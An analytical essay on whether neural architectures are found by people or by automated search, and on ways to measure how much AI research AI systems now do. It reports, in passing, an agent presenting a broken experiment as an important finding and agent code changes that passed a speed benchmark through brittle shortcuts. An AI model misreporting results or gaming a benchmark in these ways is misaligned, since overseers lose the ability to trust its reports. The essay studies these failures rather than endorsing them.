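In *AI-GAs*, the computer scientist Jeff Clune divided the field differently. On the "manual path", researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, such as convolution, attention and normalisation, and must eventually combine dozens or hundreds of them into one machine. The alternative is an "AI-generating algorithm", which learns as much as possible for itself and would have to learn architectures, learning algorithms, and training environments and data.

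This distinction depends on how many building blocks people supply, not on how they find them, so proving that the research community is a search wouldn't refute it. Clune accepts that researchers might still choose to provide some, especially the "materials" of a network, such as its types of neuron. The two paths are therefore the ends of a scale. NASNet is closer to the manual end than its reputation suggests, because people chose its dataset and took its operations from the literature.

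Clune expected search to replace the hand design of architectures, just as learned image features had replaced hand-coded ones after 2012. At the time, automatically found networks had succeeded on CIFAR and ImageNet. Language models have not yet followed this pattern. People proposed nearly all the changes in the standard 2026 block, and the main exception is the Swish function inside SwiGLU, which automated search found. But Clune was predicting what would happen over years and decades, and agents that write code have made the prediction more plausible than it looked when neural architecture search could only choose from fixed sets of options.

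Clune considered generating the environments the hardest part, because a score for a very ambitious goal can be useless or misleading. Nobody could breed intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that did best on IQ tests. Rewarding engineers for devices that heated food slightly faster would not have produced the microwave oven, which came out of radar research. For architectures, this suggests that a fixed score is more useful for improving familiar kinds of design than for finding new ones.

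### Who performed each step

Labeling a design "human" or "automated" treats at least seven decisions as one. The table lists these decisions separately for the transformer, NASNet, and the best design from ASI-Arch, the system described in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*.

| Step | Transformer (2017) | NASNet (2017) | Best ASI-Arch design (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | People: better translation | People: accurate image classification | People: beat DeltaNet, an existing design |
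| Define the space | People, who dropped recurrence | People: cells of five nodes with two inputs each | People chose the design family and the papers to draw on; agents wrote code freely within limits |
| Propose | People | Trained controller | Agents |
| Implement | People | Software, from ready-made parts | Agents |
| Test | People, using training software | Software | Software, with an agent fixing crashes |
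| Select | People, using test scores | Software, by accuracy | Software, by a formula people wrote that includes a language model's opinion |
| Validate at scale | The inventors, then other labs over several years | People, on larger images | The research team, with up to 1.3 billion weights |

In 2017, "automatically found" meant that software had taken over the four steps from proposing to selecting. ASI-Arch's agents had far more freedom in these steps and also did a little of the work of defining the search space, but people set the goal in all three columns.

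The table doesn't show how much each step contributed. The random baselines suggest that for early NAS the second row mattered more than the third. For the transformer, the most valuable decision was probably to drop recurrence, which belongs to the second row.

### Designs that agents found

ASI-Arch searched for alternatives to attention whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. It trained 1,773 models with 20 million weights each, and 1,350 beat DeltaNet. The researchers picked about 150 to retrain at 340 million weights and counted 105 as better than the existing designs. They then trained five at 1.3 billion weights. The best averaged 0.97 points more than DeltaNet on 14 tests, while Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison, averaged 0.34 more.

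The paper describes this as nearly three times Mamba2's gain, but the ratio means little because Mamba2's gain is close to the variation expected from random seeds. In the 2026 retest of transformer changes, runs of similar size that differed only in their random seed had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 for the difference between two single runs. The best design's gain is probably real. However, the five designs trained 18 to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet in the paper's efficiency test, and every model was trained on the same amount of text, so part of the improvement may come from more computation.

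A language model classified where each part of the designs came from:

| Source of the idea | All 1,773 designs | The 105 best |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 51.7% | 48.6% |
| The system's own earlier experiments | 38.2% | 44.8% |
| Original | 10.1% | 6.6% |

The best designs mostly combined gates and convolutions, which supports the second premise. But this does not distinguish agents from people, who also rely on familiar parts. The 2017 transformer combined existing parts, and human entrants in the speedrun relied mostly on ideas from elsewhere. If inherited ideas make an agent's design "really human", then the transformer really belongs to its inventors' predecessors. The second premise shows that automated designs build on earlier human work, as nearly all human designs do.

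People influenced ASI-Arch's results more directly through the scoring. One third of a design's score was a language model's rating of qualities such as elegance and novelty. The researchers instructed this model to rate DeltaNet 5 out of 10 and Gated DeltaNet 10 out of 10. This may have helped to fill the top ranks with gated designs, although Gated DeltaNet itself scored lower than DeltaNet in the final comparison (50.46 against 51.04). The system also discarded any design whose training loss was more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that the design had access to later words. That assumption is usually safe, but the rule would also discard a real improvement of that size, whereas a person could investigate the result.

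Some of the human contribution was easy to replace. When GPT-5.5, rather than the researchers, compiled the library of ideas from papers, the search did about equally well over its first 120 results.

Genesys, the system in *Language Modeling by Language Models*, imitates a research community more closely. One agent proposes a change, another reviews it like a critical referee, and others write the code. The system tests about 1,000 designs at 14 million weights and progressively fewer at larger sizes, up to five at 350 million. It began with five human designs and a library of 297 papers that people had selected. Of the five best designs it found, one averaged 61.81% at the largest size, practically the same as the GPT-style transformer's 61.78%. The other four averaged less than both that transformer and Mamba2. The paper reports that its designs won six of nine tests, but those wins were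 spread across all five designs.

The experiments with parts of Genesys removed are more informative. They measure how much the average fitness of the current population improved over the first 300 designs:

| Version of Genesys | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 4.10% |
| Without research papers | 3.37% |
| Without experimental results | 2.20% |
| Restricted to the five human starting designs | 0.01% |

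Genesys benefited most from building on its own earlier designs, and next most from experimental results. Access to human papers helped less, although the language model had presumably read many of them in training. So Genesys did more than rearrange its starting designs, even if its final designs were no better than the best of those it started with.

### An agent left alone for ten weeks

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) records everything people did while one agent worked on an image network for about ten weeks. The network was an unusual transformer in which attention compares channels (the different features computed from an image) instead of positions. The agent tested roughly 100 changes one at a time, using about 2,400 GPU-hours.

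Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about 27 points, and 79.5% of the gain came from the agent's first change, which added a feed-forward network to each block. The 2017 transformer already had these networks. After the first 13 experiments, only 6 of the next 29 changes helped, by an average of 0.17 points.

People then gave the agent access to research papers and explicitly permitted changes to the code. The share of its proposals that altered the code, and not just the settings, rose from 5% to 76%. Safdar and Saadeldin list nine interventions and call them strategic, because the agent still made every decision about individual experiments. But at least five of the nine changed what the agent could try or its goal. People raised the size limit, told the agent to prioritise structural changes, gave it a list of five directions to try, and switched it to harder images. The agent tried versions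 of all five directions.

So the agent ran the search, and people decided when to change it. Late in the project, the agent repeatedly wrote in its notes that it should move to a fundamentally different kind of operation, but each time it next proposed another variation on the current one. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of this caution to their own rule, which kept a change only if it immediately improved the score. Any researcher following that rule would move toward the nearest local optimum. They attribute the rest to the agent, which went back to small changes after a bold one failed, even when the rules allowed another attempt.

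However, the agent wasn't just copying standard designs. Transformers usually have several attention heads, but the agent tested this twice for attention between channels, found it worse both times, and kept one head. This single run is good evidence about what happened at each step, but it covers only one problem and no human researcher did the same task for comparison, so it is weak evidence about what agents can't do.

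### Replacing researchers one at a time

Suppose 1,000 researchers are looking for better architectures, and each day an agent that does the job equally well replaces one of them. The designs are human at the start and automatically found at the end, but no single replacement seems to turn one kind into the other.

The gradual change from human to automated design rules out a sharp boundary between them, but it doesn't show that there was never a real difference. In the same way, a man can go bald even though losing any single hair doesn't make him bald.

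Which researchers agents replace first matters more than how many they replace. Suppose ten of the 1,000 researchers decide which kinds of design to explore, and the other 990 test and tune them. If agents replace the 990, 99% of the community is artificial, but people still choose every direction. If agents replace the ten, only 1% is artificial, but people run experiments that agents thought of. In one important sense, the community's designs would be more automated in the second case, even though there are far fewer agents. The example has some basis in practice, since a small group of contributors accounted for most of the gain in the speedrun.

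It therefore makes more sense to replace people step by step. A design doesn't count as automatically found just because software ran the tests, since researchers have long used software to run experiments. It is usually called automatically found once software also proposes the candidates and selects among them, as with NASNet. That seems a reasonable place to draw the line for a design. The research itself may still not have been automated, because people may have made the most important choice, such as the search space or the goal.

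*GitSwarm* (Shah, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the final stage of the thought experiment. Its agents are identical and have no manager. Each one reads the shared code and results, decides what to do next, and publishes its work for the others. In one task, 12 agents had 72 hours to improve a variant of the transformer. They reduced its loss from 3.147 to 2.890 with the same amount of training text. The final design directly extended one line of work, but four of its six changes came from other lines. One change began as a failed experiment that another agent picked up 49.5 hours later.

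In a second task, some agents tested a change on 128 examples and rejected it. Other agents retested it on 512, found that it helped, and included it in the winning design. Like a research community, the swarm corrected the mistake without anyone telling it to.

People still wrote the tasks, which determined what counted as progress. On the first task, an agent working alone reached a loss of 2.690, much lower than the swarm's, mainly by widening the attention layer and training on nearly eight times as much text. Shah and colleagues consider the swarm's changes more interesting, which is a fair judgement, but the score didn't measure that. On a third task they set no limit on model size, and the best model grew from 50 million weights to about 1.72 billion, mostly in a lookup table for short sequences of text. That could be a better architecture or a loophole, depending on what people wanted.

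### Whether only a difference of degree remains

The argument against the contrast is partly right, because the labels "human-designed" and "automatically found" are too crude to describe who performed each step in designing an architecture. But the steps are not interchangeable, since whoever sets the goal and the search space limits what everyone else can find.

The strong version of the claim is false for early NAS. More compute would have helped a controller choosing among recurrent cells find a better recurrent cell, but no amount would have let it reach the transformer, so it differed from human design in kind.

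The strong version is much closer to the truth for agents that write code. They aren't limited to a fixed set of options, they return to failed ideas, and they sometimes reject standard practice when their experiments contradict it. In principle, software now seems able to do every step in the table. People still set the goals in these studies, and in the ten-week study they also had to notice when the current approach was exhausted.

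It is hard to tell how much of this reflects a limit of the agents. The experimenters set the goals by design, and ASI-Arch's main search used models from 2025 that newer ones have long surpassed. In a convincing test, agents would get a broad problem, such as making language models cheaper to run, and would decide for themselves what kind of design to pursue, how to measure success and when to change direction. If they chose about as well as good researchers do, only differences of speed and cost would remain, and the strong version would be true.

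## What this implies for measuring the automation of AI research

Governments and AI companies want to know how much of AI research is already done by AI systems, partly because automated research could speed up AI progress. If research is a search with several steps, the automated share depends on what one counts. Agents can run nearly all of a laboratory's experiments while people still choose what to look for.

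### One laboratory, five answers

Consider a hypothetical laboratory that works for a month on making its language models cheaper to train. Its ten researchers work a total of 1,600 hours at $150 an hour. Of the laboratory's 1,000 experiments, the researchers run 100 and agents run 900. The agents work for four hours on each of their experiments and use $50 of language-model time. Every experiment, whoever runs it, also uses $300 of chip time. At the end of the month, training is 1.25 times as efficient. Changes from the researchers' experiments contributed a factor of 1.195. Changes from the agents' experiments contributed a factor of 1.046, which is 20% of the logarithmic gain.

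| What one counts | Agents | People | Automated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (experiments run) | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Hours worked | 3,600 | 1,600 | 69% |
| Spending, including chips for experiments | $315,000 | $270,000 | 54% |
| Spending on agents and wages only | $45,000 | $240,000 | 16% |
| Efficiency gain | 1.046× | 1.195× | 20% |

All five figures are correct. The first looks impressive, but the average human experiment contributed 36 times as much as the average agent experiment. Some of the measures can also fall when the agents improve. If the agents did the same work twice as fast, their share of the hours would fall from 69% to 53%. If they did it for less money, their share of the spending would fall too.

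The last row, which seems the most important, credits each gain to whoever ran the winning experiment. But the people may have known where to look because the agents' failures had ruled out everything else. Suppose the people would have achieved half of the gain without agents, and the agents would have achieved 5% of it without people. Removing the agents then loses 50% of the gain, and removing the people loses 95%. These losses add up to 145% because each group makes the other more productive. Economists sometimes split such a gain by averaging what each group adds when it joins first and when it joins last (the Shapley value), which gives the agents 27.5%. A laboratory can't calculate this without knowing what each group would have achieved alone.

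### The bottleneck formula

None of these shares says how much faster research has become. Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and agents make a fraction $p$ of the work $s$ times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by

$$S=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

With $p=0.8$ and $s=10$, the unchanged work still takes 0.2 units and the rest takes 0.08, for a total of 0.28. The project is therefore about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents would make it only 5 times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

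| Share of the work sped up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

If agents work 100 times as fast as people, automating the last 1% of the work doubles the speed of the whole project. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that a laboratory could automate most tasks and still depend on people for one activity, such as setting the direction of research. Automating that activity might then greatly accelerate progress while barely changing the measured level of automation.

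The formula also predicts where researchers' time will go. In the first example, the unchanged work goes from 20% of their time to 71%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on the company's own researchers, likewise describes how the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of people's effort and become the bottleneck.

The formula is only a rough guide, because it assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the laboratory keeps doing the same mix of work. Researchers can think while agents run experiments, and they will run more experiments if each one costs less. The part that automation doesn't speed up can also include machine time, since a training run takes just as long when an agent starts it. If waiting for training runs takes up 30% of a project's time, automating everything else can make the project at most 3.3 times as fast.

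### Chan and colleagues' metrics

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for companies and outside researchers to track. Five of them measure a laboratory's resources or results:

| Metric | Expected effect of automation | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute efficiency (the yearly fall in compute needed for the same performance) | Improves faster | Better data, larger training runs |
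| Researchers' time | Moves from coding and running experiments to directing agents and checking their work | New company priorities |
| Headcount and the spread of researchers' performance | Fewer researchers, with bigger differences between them | Funding, the labour market, changes of strategy |
| Distribution of compute | More goes to agents inside the company, relative to serving customers | More efficient models, customer demand |
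| Capital share (compute costs as a percentage of all research spending) | Rises | Larger training runs, chip prices, waste |

Compute efficiency is the only one of the five that measures the result of the whole search, so thousands of pointless experiments won't improve it. But it doesn't show who did the work, and it can improve just because a company has more compute, since some changes, like the switch from LSTMs to transformers, improve efficiency more at larger scale. It also doesn't measure the best achievable performance. The compute needed to reach 50% on a benchmark can fall every year while the top score stays at 75%.

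Headcount could easily be a misleading measure of automation. Chan and colleagues point out that human work may become more valuable before full automation, because people are still needed for the bottleneck tasks, so a company might hire more of them. This seems to be happening at OpenAI, where the research and engineering staff has grown rapidly even as researchers have given agents more and more work.

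Capital share is easy to calculate from ordinary accounts, but it is not very sensitive to automation. In the invented laboratory, compute is \$345,000 of the \$585,000 total, or 59%. If the same people had run the same 1,000 experiments without agents, compute's share would have been 56%. Handing 90% of the experiments to agents therefore raises capital share by about three percentage points, which a change in chip prices could easily hide. The distribution of compute is more informative here, since agents' share of compute spending goes from zero to 13%. Chan and colleagues recommend using both measures.

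Time tracking comes closest to measuring the individual steps. Software would classify what is on a researcher's screen into categories such as designing experiments, analysing results and reviewing agents' output. It would miss thinking done away from the computer, which the speedrun interviews suggest can be a large part of the work.

To find out who chooses the direction, Chan and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about high-stakes decisions, such as launching a large training run or dividing compute between teams. Researchers would report whether an AI system proposed the options, analysed the data or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. This is the most useful of their metrics for the goal-setting and selection steps, but it is among the harder ones to collect. Companies would have to define which decisions count, the answers would reveal strategy, and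 researchers might play down the AI's role. The metrics that companies can most easily report mostly cover steps that agents have already begun to take over.

### METR's expenditure horizon

In its July analysis of the NanoGPT speedrun, METR proposed a measure of how well agents search when someone else has set the goal. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

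METR used interviews with two contributors, and a language model's estimates of the effort behind each record, to estimate that people needed about 16 hours of work per 1% speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of experiments, and retested their solutions. The retests showed that the apparent progress of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, was only noise. Opus 4.8 improved the record by about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. At the estimated rate, a person with $10,000 would have improved it by about 4%.

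The results depend heavily on the estimate of human costs:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, and at the lowest assumed cost the ranking of the two models reverses. METR acknowledges that the human estimate is very uncertain. The conclusion that the horizons were small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human effort behind the speedrun is more reliable than any individual figure.

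An advantage of the measure over success rates is that it includes the cost of failed attempts. Experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and when an agent tries hundreds of variants to find a small gain, all of them count towards the total. The measure covers proposing, implementing, testing and selecting, all within a problem that people defined.

The measure works less well when progress comes in jumps. METR found that the human cost of a 1% gain had stayed surprisingly stable since early 2025, but in October one entry made the speedrun six times as fast, so a straight line fitted to the earlier records would have greatly underestimated what another few thousand dollars of human effort could achieve. METR also tested agents working alone, whereas most researchers work with them. If an agent is better than a person at every budget, the curves never cross and the horizon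 is undefined. METR notes that if this were true across frontier AI research, the research would count as automated under many definitions.

### Success rates at OpenAI

In November, a second report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), looked at the tasks researchers actually give to agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models.

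The 46% is a share of the tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to hand over to agents, not a share of all OpenAI's research. If researchers handed over half of all tasks of that length, agents would complete 23% of the total unaided.

The doubling since March is also hard to interpret because, as OpenAI cautions, researchers may have changed what they delegate. If agents always succeeded at 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, raising the share of easy tasks from 5% to 43% would raise the overall success rate from 23% to 46%. But OpenAI's September report says that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level work, so the success rate probably understates how much agents had improved.

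OpenAI's other figures differ widely on how far automation has gone. In mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, or 76% of all hours. The median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at OpenAI's list prices, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds the same recent trend. Judged by spending, agents' contribution would be doubling roughly every month, while their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks took seven months to double.

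A hypothetical survey question in the November report gives a better measure of agents' value. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep using agents. If output is proportional to headcount, 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without, so agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. A figure of 3.1 extra workdays per human workday would suggest a much larger gain. The bottleneck formula gives the same 1.7 whether agents double the speed of 80% of the work or make 44% of it ten times as fast. So even a perfect measure of the total benefit wouldn't be enough to determine how much of the work agents had taken over.

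OpenAI also sorted the words its agents produced by phase of research, using a scheme from Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Planning made up a minimal fraction of the words. This is weak evidence that agents do little of the planning, because deciding takes few words. One sentence was enough to propose replacing recurrence with self-attention. OpenAI provides better evidence by stating directly that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

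### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tested whether agents could do its own staff's jobs, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing charts, and graded the results against the standards it applies to employees. In the first round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the requirements. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 had reached 82%, with GPT-6.2 Astra at 65%. None of the six models met the full standard on any task.

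One could therefore say that agents had automated 82% of this work or none of it. Hong and colleagues favour the stricter reading, because someone has to find and fix each mistake, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it. But this reading treats a model that fails one requirement like a model that fails all of them, so it would show no progress until a model met them all.

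The models' mistakes are more informative than the averages. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. The code worked and the experiment ran, so a count of completed experiments would have included it as a success. In the November round, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempts and prefer their own output to better human work. These are weaknesses in proposing and selecting ideas, which matter more in a search than the ability to run a test.

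Epoch studies AI and doesn't train frontier models, so its tasks only partly resemble the work of a laboratory. The test also has a bias that any lasting benchmark of automation will share. Epoch dropped a chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and now partly automates that step. If testers remove each task that agents master, the remaining tasks will always look hard to automate. Chan and colleagues point out that surveys have the same problem, because researchers may stop thinking of an automated task as part of their job.

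### One researcher or the whole field

Most of these measures compare an agent with a single person, which is the right comparison for a company deciding whether to hire someone. But if the research community finds architectures through a collective search, an agent as good as one researcher automates only one participant's work. Whether AI progress could continue without people then depends on how agents compare with the whole field.

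Running many copies of an agent does not automatically close this gap. Suppose each searcher has a 2% chance of finding an important improvement in a year. A hundred searchers working independently have an 87% chance that at least one of them finds it:

$$1-(1-0.02)^{100}\approx 0.87$$

If a hundred agents all try the same things, their combined chance of success is still 2%, the same as one agent's. Real agents are somewhere between identical and independent, and most of the models on the speedrun's optimizer track came up with similar ideas. People who read the same papers aren't independent either, so measuring the variety of what each group tries would be more useful than counting its members.

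Researchers also rely on other people's work, which their own timesheets don't record. METR used a language model to estimate that a speedrun change copied from elsewhere took about 2 hours per 1% gain, and an invented one about eight times as long. The copied changes appear quicker because other people had already spent time developing them. Published estimates of the resources used in research, such as Barnett's lower bounds, also leave out unreported failures. If an agent's log includes every failed run and the human record doesn't, people will look more efficient than they are.

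A laboratory's internal records can make it look more independent than it is. If agents did all the work inside a laboratory but half of its gains came from papers by people elsewhere, the laboratory would look fully automated. Its progress would still slow down if those people stopped publishing.

### Who deserves the credit

An agent's training data include decades of results from the human search. When the agent proposes a good change, it may have worked the idea out, adapted it from a paper or remembered the answer. Two precautions help distinguish these cases.

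One way to avoid crediting an agent for known improvements is to start it from the latest record, whose code already includes the best-known ones. Another is to use a model whose training data end before the later records appeared, so that it can't have seen the answers. METR tried to combine the two. In runs from an old record, GPT-5.5 made changes very similar to three changes from later records without mentioning them, and METR couldn't tell whether it had remembered them. METR therefore started its main runs from a March 2026 record, and when it asked the models what had come next, none of them knew.

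The precautions conflict. A recent starting point may already contain work by other agents, as METR's did, which leaves fewer of the gains that agents find easily. With an older starting point, the model's training data is more likely to include the work that followed. A model with an early training cut-off is also an old model, so its results may be weak evidence about current models.

Neither precaution removes what a model has learned from the general literature. An agent that applied a forgotten 1987 method to the latest record would pass both tests, but it would still deserve credit, as a person would.

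The more important question is whether agents could keep making progress after using up the ideas that people have left them. Only a long experiment could answer this, in which agents would build only on their own results after a set date and researchers would track whether the gains stop.

### Who chooses and who checks

An agent's success rate doesn't measure the work somebody does to choose the task and judge the result. Both steps take skill and time, and leaving them out makes agents look more useful than they are.

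Suppose an agent succeeds at a fraction $q$ of tasks, and checking its work takes a fraction $c$ of the time that a person would need to do the task. If the agent fails, the person does the task by hand. Delegating then makes the person faster by a factor of

$$s=\frac{1}{c+(1-q)}$$

For a three-hour task with half an hour of checking, delegating speeds up the work by a factor of 1.4 if the success rate is 46%, 2.7 if it is 79%, and only 1.1 if it is 25%. Delegating wastes time if checking takes a larger fraction of the task's time than the success rate $q$. The formula is a little pessimistic, because a failed attempt can still be useful and researchers can do other work while they wait. But OpenAI's September report suggests that humans contribute a lot to longer tasks. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one intervention.

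Validation can also change the result. After METR retested the agents' speedrun solutions, the contest's maintainer reviewed the individual changes. The ones worth merging accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The others had also reduced the measured time, but the maintainer rejected some of them as brittle, including one that froze part of the network just before it reached the target.

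### What task-level measures are good for

A defender of task-level measures can reply that they are meant to track which work people no longer have to do, not to assign credit for discoveries. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether a task produced 1% of the gains or 50%. The 79% figure, for example, matters a great deal to a research engineer whose job is to monitor training runs.

OpenAI's most convincing evidence that agents have replaced human labour comes from its internal technical support. Several of its teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical support channel have also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has picked up the traffic. We can see from this that agents have taken over some of the support work without having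 to decide who deserves credit for an architecture.

Task-level measures can also give earlier warning than compute efficiency, which improves only after better methods exist. If success rates for proposing ideas or interpreting results began to rise as fast as those for monitoring, this would suggest that a bottleneck was about to disappear. To detect this, companies would need to report success rates separately for each step, because the average can rise even if the slowest step does not improve.

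However, automating tasks is different from replacing researchers. When coding takes less time, researchers can move to the remaining steps, as the bottleneck formula predicts, and their employer may want more people.

### What a laboratory would have to log

To measure its automation properly, a laboratory would have to keep a record of each line of research, including those it abandoned. An entry for one change to an architecture might look like this:

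| What to record | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Goal and search space | A person asked for cheaper attention and ruled out changes to the data |
| Source of the idea | An agent adapted it from a 2024 paper |
| Starting design | An earlier design that another agent had found |
| Trials | 40, of which 37 failed |
| Resources | 6 human hours, $2,000 of agent use, $12,000 of chip time |
| Interventions | 3, one of which changed the direction of the work |
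| Selection | An agent shortlisted three versions, and a person chose one |
| Validation | Three retraining runs at a larger size reduced the gain from 2.0% to 1.2% |
| Outcome | The company used it in its next model |

Anyone with such records could calculate all the shares in the first table and see which steps people still performed. The trials and resources would show how much compute and other resources failed trials used, and the starting designs would show how often agents built on each other's work. Much of this information already exists in some form, since companies closely track compute for planning and agents keep detailed logs. Recording the reasons for human decisions would take more effort, so a laboratory might do this for a random sample of projects.

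Records alone can't show what would have happened without agents. To find out, a laboratory would have to randomly assign some projects to people alone, agents alone and mixed teams, with the same budget. Chan and colleagues recommend such comparisons for evaluation tasks but warn that they are expensive and that the results depend on the participants' skill. Running them on real projects would cost more, because the laboratory would have to withhold tools that its researchers value highly.

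Outsiders would also need some way to trust the figures. Companies may exaggerate automation to impress customers or understate it to avoid regulation, and the most useful entries would reveal their research strategy. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report confidentially to governments, with possibly only industry totals published, and that independent organisations check the data. OpenAI has proposed that laboratories publish indicators of AI speeding up its own development. These would be much easier to compare if every company counted the same steps and included its failed experiments.
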